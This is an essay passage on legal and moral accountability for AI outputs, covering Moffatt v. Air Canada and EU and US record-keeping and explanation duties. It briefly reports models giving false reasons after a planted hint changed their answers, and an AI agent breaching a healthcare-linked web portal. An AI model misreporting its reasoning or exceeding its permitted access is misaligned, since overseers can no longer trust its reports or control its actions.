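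The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor owes the forum an explanation, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may also face consequences, and without that possibility the actor is only providing information. A company that put its entire log online would be transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum would have to examine the log.

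Answerability is central to this definition. Blame is one judgement the forum may reach, and liability is one consequence it may impose. An organisation may explain itself fully and deserve no blame, or it may be held liable without explaining anything.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in requiring both causation and fault for blame. A clerk who sends a wrong letter after careful checks has helped cause a harm without being at fault, while one who skips the checks is at fault even if every letter turns out to be right.

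### How a missing trace might leave nobody responsible

Let a *trace* be any evidence that shows which documents led a model to make a claim. The argument that responsibility depends on one goes as follows:

1. Holding somebody to account for a claim requires learning why the claim was made.
2. Without a trace, nobody can learn that.
3. So without a trace, nobody can hold anyone to account for the claim.

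The first premise has support in research on accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a description of accountability as including "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". The second premise rests on the reasons that source reports are unreliable and training sources are hard to find.

Even if both premises are true, the argument could show at most that the people responsible will not be held to account, not that nobody is responsible. A thief whom nobody catches is still guilty. Failing to hold responsible people to account is a bad outcome too, but it calls for a different remedy.

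The word "why" is also ambiguous, and the argument works only if it has the same meaning in both premises. It could refer to what caused the model to write the sentence, or to why an organisation relied on it. The second premise is most plausible if "why" refers to the cause, since only a trace shows what the model drew on. But Bovens requires the actor to explain its own conduct, which fits the organisation's reasons for relying on the sentence. A benefits office can explain that it chose a product, tested it on 50 letters and told staff to check every figure, without knowing what caused one wrong sentence.

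A defender of the view that responsibility depends on a traceable record can reply that the cause of a sentence is often also a fact about the conduct of the office using the system. If a wrong figure came from an old file that somebody forgot to delete, the office may never discover that mistake without a trace. This seems right, and it makes a trace potentially important evidence about conduct, but it doesn't follow that every judgement about conduct depends on one.

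### Compensation without an explanation

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's website stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt flew, applied within a week of the first booking, and was still asking for a partial refund three months later.

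In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The airline had given the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision leaves open whether the chatbot was a language model or a program that followed a fixed script.

The tribunal did not need to know where the chatbot's statement came from, because no element of negligent misrepresentation concerns a statement's source. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".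 Rivers considered the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

An explanation might have mattered most on the question of negligence. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but discussed no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot. Rivers reasoned mainly that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website over another. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. In a case with more money at stake, a court might want to hear about testing and supervision before it found negligence. The airline could supply that evidence even if it could not trace the one answer Moffatt received.

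The airline's failure to produce evidence also hurt it on other points. It relied on terms in its contract but did not produce them, so that defence failed. An employee had told Moffatt that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way, and Air Canada offered no other figure. Rivers drew an *adverse inference*, an assumption that a party has withheld evidence because it would not help their case, and accepted the $380. Such an inference is fair when the party could easily have produced the evidence, but it would be less fair if an airline failed to name a training source that it had no way to find.

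The case refutes the first premise if "holding to account" means making someone pay. *Strict liability* requires even less, because the injured person does not have to prove fault. Cooper and colleagues favour it for many harms from AI because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm.

A defender of the argument can reply that paying compensation is different from being accountable. Cooper and colleagues also distinguish liability, which means compensating for a harm, from accountability, which means answering for it. Air Canada paid Moffatt without ever explaining how the wrong answer had come about, so nobody outside the company learned what had gone wrong.

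Moffatt's compensation may well have depended on the screenshot he kept of the chatbot's answer, though it did not depend on a record of the claim's source. Without the screenshot, the airline might have disputed what the chatbot had written, and the case could have come down to Moffatt's word.

### Checking a claim without knowing its origin

Someone who asks why a claim was made may also be asking for the grounds for it, and anyone can look for those without a record of how the system produced the claim. Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answer with its own bereavement page. If an organisation could easily have discovered that a claim was false but did not check, a forum already has the main fact it needs to blame the organisation.

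This kind of checking also works on a large scale. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites a check of research proposals that an advanced model had drafted without access to the literature. In that check, 44.5% of the references were found to be fabricated. A person can identify fabricated references with a library catalogue, without knowing where the model got them.

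Kubsch argues that readers judge a claim partly by its source and partly by how well it fits what they already know. Readers can still use the second test when the source is unknown, but only if they know enough to notice a conflict. Even then they may not use it, because confident, fluent writing encourages trust whether or not the content deserves it. A bereaved traveller is unlikely to notice an error in an airline's refund policy, so it matters that Rivers put the duty to check on the airline.

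Some claims can't be checked independently. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise consultations, and a summary states that the patient denied having chest pain. The patient has since died, the doctor doesn't remember, and nobody kept the recording. The best remaining evidence would be a log showing whether the transcript given to the model included the denial. The second premise is therefore strongest for reports of particular events, which can't be looked up in a reference book and are common in the work of hospitals, police forces and benefits offices.

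### Choosing to work without records

If the hospital could have kept the transcript and decided not to, that decision may itself be the fault. People commonly reason this way about ignorance in general. A driver who never had the brakes tested cannot escape blame by saying nobody knew they were worn. Similarly, an organisation that chose a product without logs should not benefit when nobody can tell what happened.

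This is a good reply to the argument's conclusion, but a missing log does not cause a false sentence, so keeping no log is a different fault from making the false claim, and often a smaller one. The missing log makes the harm worse mainly afterwards, when the organisation can't find the other people affected. An organisation that checked its output carefully but kept poor records deserves blame for the records, but not necessarily for an error its checks missed.

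Matthias raises a deeper objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, the user takes over control from the manufacturer by understanding how the product behaves. For example, a man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

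Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The user did not choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Nobody could have inspected what it had learned, either. An older, rule-based program stores its facts as statements that a programmer can read and correct, but a neural network does not. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some machines to be responsible for what they do, and that society cannot realistically give them up.

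However, better records would not close this gap. Even if a perfect log showed exactly why the lift stayed away, the manufacturer still could not have predicted it. Matthias is concerned with control before the event, while the argument from a missing trace is about evidence afterwards. Anyone who accepts Matthias's view should expect some harms to have no responsible person even when the trace is complete.

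Matthias concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. The lack of an alternative may also protect a developer who cannot link a model's facts to their training sources, since no dependable method exists, but it does not help a deployer who could have switched on a log.

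He also discusses the suggestion that a human expert should check the output. His strongest case is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, where checking is impossible because the machine is there to replace the missing expert. In an office that uses a model to draft letters, by contrast, staff can read each letter before sending it, so they control what the office sends even if they cannot predict what the model will write.

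Even in Matthias's hard cases, victims can still get help. He notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can share the cost through taxes and insurance. He generally treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look larger than it is. A public fund could compensate a patient for a false diagnosis in a remote clinic even if nobody deserves blame for it.

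### Responsible people whom nobody can identify

Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the paper by Cooper and colleagues, argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. She worried that people who deserved blame would not step forward, either because they were puzzled about who was at fault or because they wanted to avoid blame. This supports a more modest version of the argument, in which a missing trace hides the people responsible but does not make them less responsible.

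Cooper and colleagues apply her four barriers to machine learning. The first, *many hands*, is that so many people may contribute to a harm that nobody can isolate the faulty part. A company may build a product on another company's model, which contains components from others. The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. If a system for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate, its developers can present any missed tumour as an expected error, even if negligence caused it. Calling a false citation a "hallucination" can excuse it in the same way.

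The third barrier is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the death but had no intent. Medsker and Virmani (2026) make a similar complaint about AI agents in *The accountability vacuum*. They write that citing "autonomous behavior" can seem to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible, even though people chose the agent's goals and permissions. The fourth barrier is that software companies claim strong ownership rights but disclaim liability. Some also refuse outside audits because they say their systems are trade secrets, so the company best able to explain an error may have the right to withhold the explanation.

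These barriers can change. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers came to expect developers to correct unfair discrimination by algorithms, though they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable bug. They also describe tracing harms through the many people involved as "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". That optimism is reasonable for documents that software puts in a prompt, because a log can record them, but less so for training data.

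Bovens offers a way around the problem of many hands that does not require tracing each person's contribution. A forum can treat the whole organisation as a single actor and leave it to find out which employee did what, as the tribunal did with Air Canada. This works inside one organisation, but it does not settle how to divide blame between a deployer and a separate company that supplied the software, because no single body above them both can be held to account.

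### Blame that falls on the nearest person

A forum may respond to this difficulty by blaming whoever is easiest to find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

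Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

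The operators made mistakes, and Elish does not deny it, but they were interpreting the situation from bad information, under conditions others had created. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, is not a good example of a moral crumple zone, because he could have refused to rely on cases he was unable to find.

Employees who approve AI drafts may be closer to the operators. Suppose a claims handler approves 200 letters in a day, and one contains a false statement. A manager who has only the finished letter sees the handler's name under the error. A full log might show that the search software supplied outdated guidance, that the handler had two minutes for each letter, and that he or she had corrected 30 other mistakes that week. Medsker and Virmani, writing on AIhub, argue that such workers take the blame for errors and also do the routine correction that prevents most failures, while the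 AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. A log that recorded drafts and human edits separately would make this work visible.

Records alone do not guarantee fair blame. Investigators reconstructed the events at Three Mile Island in detail, and the presidential commission identified systemic problems, but it still stated that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. People can also use a log selectively, quoting the entry that shows who clicked "approve" and ignoring the rest. Without a log, however, the handler has little to offer in defence except memory.

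### People who cannot explain themselves either

Another objection to the first premise is that we hold people responsible even though their memory and self-knowledge are also poor and they regularly give false accounts of why they did something.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one study, passers-by compared items of clothing whose positions varied at random. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, people chose the item on the far right far more often than chance would predict. Nobody gave its position as a reason; they offered other explanations, and virtually everyone denied the effect when asked about it. This resembles the tests in which a planted hint changed a model's answer and the model gave some other reason.

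How much this proves about people is disputed. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) quotes Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion that their evidence fitted "the most pessimistic view" of such reports, and describes a polarised debate between them and Ericsson and Simon, who defended verbal reports. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, since it was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies but no empirical research programme was continuing its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptical readings of the clothing study mistake what people can be expected to introspect. For example, a shopper may accurately report that one item looked better made without knowing what made it look that way.

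People also misremember where they learned things. Psychologists call the ability to identify the origin of a memory *source monitoring*. When it fails, a person may remember a fact correctly but attribute it to the wrong person or publication, much as someone at West Midlands Police apparently confused a Google search with a Copilot one.

The comparison with people weakens the first premise. If responsibility required a true account of what caused a statement, few people would be responsible for much of what they say. But the comparison doesn't make a model's reports of its sources more reliable, and people differ from models in ways that matter to a forum.

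A forum can cross-examine a person and compare the answers with documents and other witnesses. In *Mata*, Schwartz's shifting accounts counted against him. He had been present at the events and had something to lose by lying about them. A model has no reputation or licence to lose. Its developer can retrain it, but retraining repairs the model rather than punishing it. *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* similarly argues that the ordinary idea of accountability becomes hard to apply in large organisations, because nobody can have the same sort of relationship with a system as with a human being.

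A model is easier to investigate than a person in one respect, because an investigator can rerun a saved prompt with and without a suspect document. An investigator can't run the same test on a clerk who read a misleading memo, because no one can restore the clerk's earlier state of mind.

Institutions keep files to make up for unreliable human memory. A hospital records each dose a patient receives rather than relying on a nurse to remember it months later. The comparison with people therefore weakens the claim that a missing trace removes responsibility, but strengthens the case for keeping logs. It would be odd to require a written record from a nurse, who may remember something, but not from a system that can only generate a new account.

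### What a missing trace damages most

Compensating an injured person who comes forward is least affected by the lack of a traceable record. Moffatt had to prove what the chatbot had written and what relying on it had cost, and neither required a trace. Judging whether an organisation was careless is harder without a trace but often still possible, because the organisation can describe how it tested the system and checked its output, and a forum can criticise it if it did neither.

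The lack of a traceable record hinders correction much more. Bovens treats learning as one of the main purposes of accountability, because an institution that has to face its mistakes should get better at avoiding them. An Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. To fix the problem, the airline had to know what had caused it. If the chatbot followed a script, somebody could rewrite one sentence. If a RAG system had retrieved an old policy, the airline needed to replace the document. If a language model had failed to use the right document, neither step would have helped.

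It is also much harder to find the other people affected. Suppose 300 travellers received the same wrong advice and each lost as much as Moffatt. Together they would be owed about $195,000. If the airline kept no record of its chats and only 20 travellers took screenshots, it would pay about $13,000. The missing record would save the airline about $182,000 at the expense of the other 280. Compensation is therefore only secure for people who know they have a claim and can prove it. A record of the chats alone would help to find the rest, though a trace would also help to find differently worded errors, as it did for the benefits office.

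A trace may be most necessary for dividing fault between a provider and a deployer. Suppose another company had supplied Air Canada's chatbot, and the airline wanted that company to repay the $650.88. A log might show that the airline had left an outdated policy in the document collection, which would suggest that the airline was at fault. If it instead showed that the software had supplied the correct policy and the model's answer had contradicted it, that would suggest that the provider was at fault, unless the provider had warned that staff must check such answers. Without a log, each company could blame the other with little proof. Moffatt would already have the money, and the airline would probably have to absorb the whole loss, even if the provider had caused it, because the airline was the company that the customer could identify and sue.

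## Legal duties to keep records, and the cost of having none

Neither EU nor US law has a general rule that companies must log what their AI systems write, though Air Canada would have needed such a log to recover its loss from a chatbot supplier. Some laws require records for particular uses of AI. Others let an affected person demand information, or put a party that cannot produce evidence at a disadvantage in court. These rules are poorly coordinated, and the company that owes an explanation often lacks the evidence to give one.

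### Who must keep records

The main record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, assessing claims for public benefits, and certain tasks in policing, border control and the courts. The category also includes AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system, both by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must show when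 each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

The Act gives no such list for a language model that assesses benefit claims, and it does not mention the full prompt, the retrieved passages or the model version. A provider might argue that timestamps and error codes are enough, and a regulator might reply that nobody could identify a risk from them. Technical standards should eventually settle the details, but difficulties with them helped to delay the rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

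Article 12 does not require logs to identify the training source of a claim. The closest requirement is in the technical documentation, where the provider must describe its training data sets "where relevant", including their provenance. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years, but it would not help anyone trace a single answer to its source because, like the public summaries of training data, it describes whole collections.

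Articles 19 and 26(6), as amended, require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs they control (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. A national authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons, but these articles give an affected person no such right.

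The words "under their control" limit the customer's duty to keep logs. If a vendor stores every log on its own servers and gives its customer no access, the customer complies without keeping any. The vendor then has the duty, although the customer will receive the complaints.

Six months would have been long enough for the invented claimant who complained about her benefits letter after three months, but not for a complaint two years later. It is unclear whether her office's system would count as high-risk if the office were in the EU. The Act lists software that evaluates eligibility for benefits as high-risk, but it exempts some narrow and preparatory tasks, which may include drafting a letter about a decision staff have already made.

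Most of the real cases would probably fall outside the duty no matter where they had happened. The list covers AI that helps judges research the law, but not AI that helps a lawyer like Schwartz. A chatbot that answers questions about air fares doesn't fit any listed use, and a Copilot search for a football club's last match doesn't obviously fit one either.

The logging duties have also not started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick adds that a listed system on the EU market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030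 even if nobody modifies them.

A private lender could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system without these logs as long as nobody changes it much. It may be hard to leave a system built on a language model unchanged, because providers often replace their models. The lender might then need logs if a new underlying model counts as a substantial modification.

American securities firms have had a stricter duty for decades. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers, to keep their business communications for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. The storage system must either prevent changes or keep an audit trail from which someone can recreate the original.

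The rule makes no exception for text that a model wrote. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, reminded firms in a 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. If a broker's chatbot tells a customer that a bond is safe, the firm has to keep the message, just as it has to keep an email that a model drafted and an adviser sent. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep the adviser's prompt and the unsent draft. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used, but as good practice rather than a requirement.

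The SEC can penalize a firm heavily for missing records without showing that any customer was harmed. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because employees had discussed business by text message and WhatsApp on personal phones and the firm had not preserved the messages.

Even this regime mainly covers what a firm wrote and received, not what a model relied on. A broker could keep the chatbot's message about the bond and still be unable to tell whether the model received the right prospectus. California requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report, which goes further than most rules because it preserves a stage before the finished document.

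### What an affected person may demand

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anyone can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If the data did not come from that person, the organisation must provide "any available information as to their source". For example, a lender that bought somebody's address from a data broker should be able to name the broker. This right looks well suited to tracing the source of false statements that chatbots make about people.

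In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb tried to use this right against OpenAI by filing a complaint on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that correction was impossible and that it could block the date only by filtering everything about him. It also didn't tell him what data it had processed, where the data came from or who had received them.

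noyb's lawyer, Maartje de Graaf, argued that a company can clearly keep records of its training data and so have at least some idea of the sources. That is true of data sets, but a list of data sets would not explain the birth date. Some web page may have contained the same error, in which case OpenAI would need a way to find it. Or the model may have produced a plausible date that appeared in no document about Schrems, and then there is no page to find.

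The word "available" helps OpenAI, since a company can't hand over information it does not have. noyb could reply that the GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, and that a company should not escape a duty by building a product that cannot meet it. The law's preamble offers a compromise for the notices organisations must give people about their data. An organisation that cannot give the data's origin because it used various sources should provide general information. If the same approach applied here, Schrems would probably receive a description of web scraping and licensed text without learning anything more about the date.

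An earlier question is whether a date that a model made up is personal data at all. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A date of birth given in answer to a direct question surely appears factual. So does the output behind another noyb complaint, in which ChatGPT said that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and mixed the story with true details of his life. noyb asked for an order to delete the output and adjust the model, which is more urgent for someone accused of murder than learning where the story came from.

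No authority has yet decided the birth-date case. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply in June 2024, which noyb considered incomplete. In September 2024, the Austrian authority considered that the case was not for it alone to handle. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit of the Irish regulator in January 2025. In autumn 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending, two years and five months after filing.

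Other enforcement has produced little guidance. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that on 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's privacy regulator had imposed on OpenAI. The fine had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period when ChatGPT launched. The court had not yet published its reasons, and the fine concerned matters such as the legal basis for training and the lack of age checks. The annulment therefore doesn't clarify whether a developer must be able to name the source of a claim.

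People have had more success when they asked how an automated system reached a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU Court of Justice held that the credit company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data.

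The court thought a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It suggested that the company could instead tell her how much the outcome would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to the regulator or court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see.

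The requirement to explain what the company *actually* applied resembles the idea of a faithful explanation. A lender that used a language model could hardly meet it by asking the model, months later, why it had rejected somebody. The lender could rerun the prompt with a higher income and see whether the result changed. This is close to what the court suggested, but the lender can do it only if it has kept the prompt. The ruling does not require anyone to identify what a model learned from which document.

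Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score itself, so the duty fell on a company that held the evidence. Article 86 of the AI Act puts a similar duty on the deployer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision seriously affects someone, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

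The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law already provides it, and a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may remain secondary to the GDPR. But the GDPR right to an explanation mainly concerns fully automated decisions. Article 86 also covers decisions that an official makes after reading the system's recommendation, which is how many offices use AI.

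The consumer group BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. An explanation can meet that standard without naming a source. If the benefits office told its claimant that the system had compared her income with a limit of £1,450, she could look up the current limit and find the mistake. She would not need to know which old file the limit came from, but the office would, in order to find the other letters.

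Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the amendment postponed only parts of a different chapter. But that chapter contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 86 is probably of little use until those rules apply in December 2027.

### Who loses when the evidence is missing

In court, a missing record hurts whoever needed it to prove something. In product liability cases, this has usually been the injured person, who must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts part of that burden to the manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

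Suppose an app tells a patient to take 25 mg of a drug instead of 2.5 mg, and she ends up in hospital. She sues the company that makes the app. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, such as a screenshot and her medical records, the court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be proportionate and take trade secrets into account. It may require the company to compile its data into a new document rather than just hand over raw files.

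The directive then tells the court when to presume what the patient would otherwise have to prove:

- The app was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence as ordered.
- The app was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
- The defect caused the harm if the patient has established the defect and the harm is typical of it.
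- The app was defective, or the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the patient shows that the point is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and a log may be its best way to do so. The log might show, for instance, that the patient had typed the name of a different drug. The directive's preamble says that a product breaks a safety requirement if, for example, it lacks the means to log its operation when the law requires them. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, a high-risk system without logs could therefore count as defective until its maker proves otherwise.

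The directive leaves out many of the harms that wrong statements cause. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's air fare or a wrongly refused benefit.

The new directive may also not cover every wrong statement that leads to an injury. According to its preamble, information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice in an Austrian newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The advice was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic skin reaction.

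The app's maker could argue that a wrong dose is likewise just bad information. The patient could answer that her complaint is about software that miscalculated, not about a printed text. Her argument seems stronger, because the directive names software as a product and an app that recommends doses is supposed to get them right. The answer is less obvious for a general chatbot, and courts have yet to rule on it.

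The directive also does not normally apply to a deployer, such as a hospital that recommended the app. The European Commission proposed a companion law that could have applied to deployers of high-risk systems, with disclosure duties and a presumption of causation for claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

US federal courts look more closely at why the evidence is missing. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a current or foreseeable lawsuit. It applies if the party lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be replaced from elsewhere. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order whatever is necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, or decide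 the case against the party, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

This gives a company little reason to create a log. A company that routinely deletes its prompts after 30 days, before anyone has complained, normally faces no sanction, and one that never switched on logging has not lost anything under the rule. A company that keeps careful logs but carelessly deletes them during a dispute is in a worse legal position than either.

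The European directive shares some of this weakness, because a manufacturer only has to disclose evidence at its disposal. But the presumption for excessively difficult cases doesn't depend on why the evidence is missing, so it could help a patient even if the app never kept a log. A manufacturer that keeps no records therefore takes a bigger risk under the directive than under Rule 37(e).

Proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would put the burden on the party that wants to use an AI system's output as evidence. Suppose an insurer asks a court to accept a model's finding that 312 of 5,000 claims follow the same fraudulent pattern, and calls no expert to explain it. The insurer would have to show that the finding meets the standard for expert testimony, which requires that it help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the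 system reliably applied to the case.

An insurer that couldn't show which claim files the model had received would struggle to prove that the data were sufficient. A log would solve that problem, but the insurer would still need test results to show that the method worked. The rule would also make it hard to use a model's source report as evidence of where an answer came from, because nobody has shown that such reports are reliable outside narrow experiments.

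The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until 16 February 2026. Under the usual procedure, which ends with the Supreme Court and Congress, it could not take effect before December 2027. Judges can already demand some proof under an existing rule, which lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces accurate results.

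### When one company owes the explanation and another has the records

Article 86 may require an employer to explain why it rejected a job applicant, even if another company built the screening tool on a third company's model. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. Companies that connect their systems to an AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the retrieved documents, or the thresholds and later processing that shaped a particular result.

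For the rejected applicant, the evidence might be divided as follows.

| Evidence | Who probably has it | How the employer could get it |
|---|---|---|
| The application, the score and the recruiter's notes | Employer | It already has them |
| Full prompt, retrieved passages and scoring rules | Vendor of the tool | Access to the vendor's logs, if the contract provides it |
| Model version and dates of changes | Vendor or model developer | A contract term requiring notice of changes |
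| Training data | Model developer | Little beyond a public summary |

The AI Act deals with part of this problem. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the tool's vendor, to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access these suppliers will give the vendor so that it can comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The employer is not a party to the agreement, but it does receive the vendor's instructions, which must explain, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

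The employer can negotiate the rest. It could require the vendor to keep every full prompt for as long as an applicant can bring a claim, supply a copy within ten days of a request, and give notice before changing the model. When a vendor processes personal data on a customer's behalf, the GDPR already requires their contract to oblige the vendor to help answer people's requests about their data.

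Contracts work best for customers with bargaining power. A large bank can insist on such terms, while a small charity normally has to accept whatever the vendor offers. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers. It noted that deployers often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks or prevent harm. The same reasoning applies to records, because a vendor can build one logging system for all its customers more cheaply than each customer can build its own.

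An employer may also have reasons not to ask for access. In American litigation, a party must generally produce documents that it has the legal right to obtain, even if another company stores them. A right to the vendor's logs could therefore create a duty to preserve them, with penalties if they are lost. The AI Act's retention duty also depends on whether the employer controls the logs. For the applicant, these duties are a reason the employer should have access, but an employer worried about lawsuits might prefer to know less.

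A contract can't supply a record that the vendor never made or a training source that the developer can't find. The applicant also isn't a party to the contract and usually could not enforce it.

Australia's parliamentary Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence delivered its final report on 24 November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. As Neely summarises Recommendation 22, when an AI agent carries out a task for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, the law must be able to hold that person or company accountable. Neely concludes that the company therefore bears the risk if the records are poor.

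That would stop a company from blaming its agent, as Air Canada seemed to blame its chatbot. But the recommendation, at least in Neely's summary, would not help the company get the provider's records. The company could be clearly responsible for an agent's purchase and still depend on the provider to find out what instructions the agent had received.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, and the breach did not come to light until September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. The experts could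 learn of a breach without waiting for the company to announce it. With enough access, they could also test whether a developer's logs are complete, which a customer cannot do from the outside. But they would probably not investigate one rejected job application, and their presence would not give the applicant or the employer a right to any logs.
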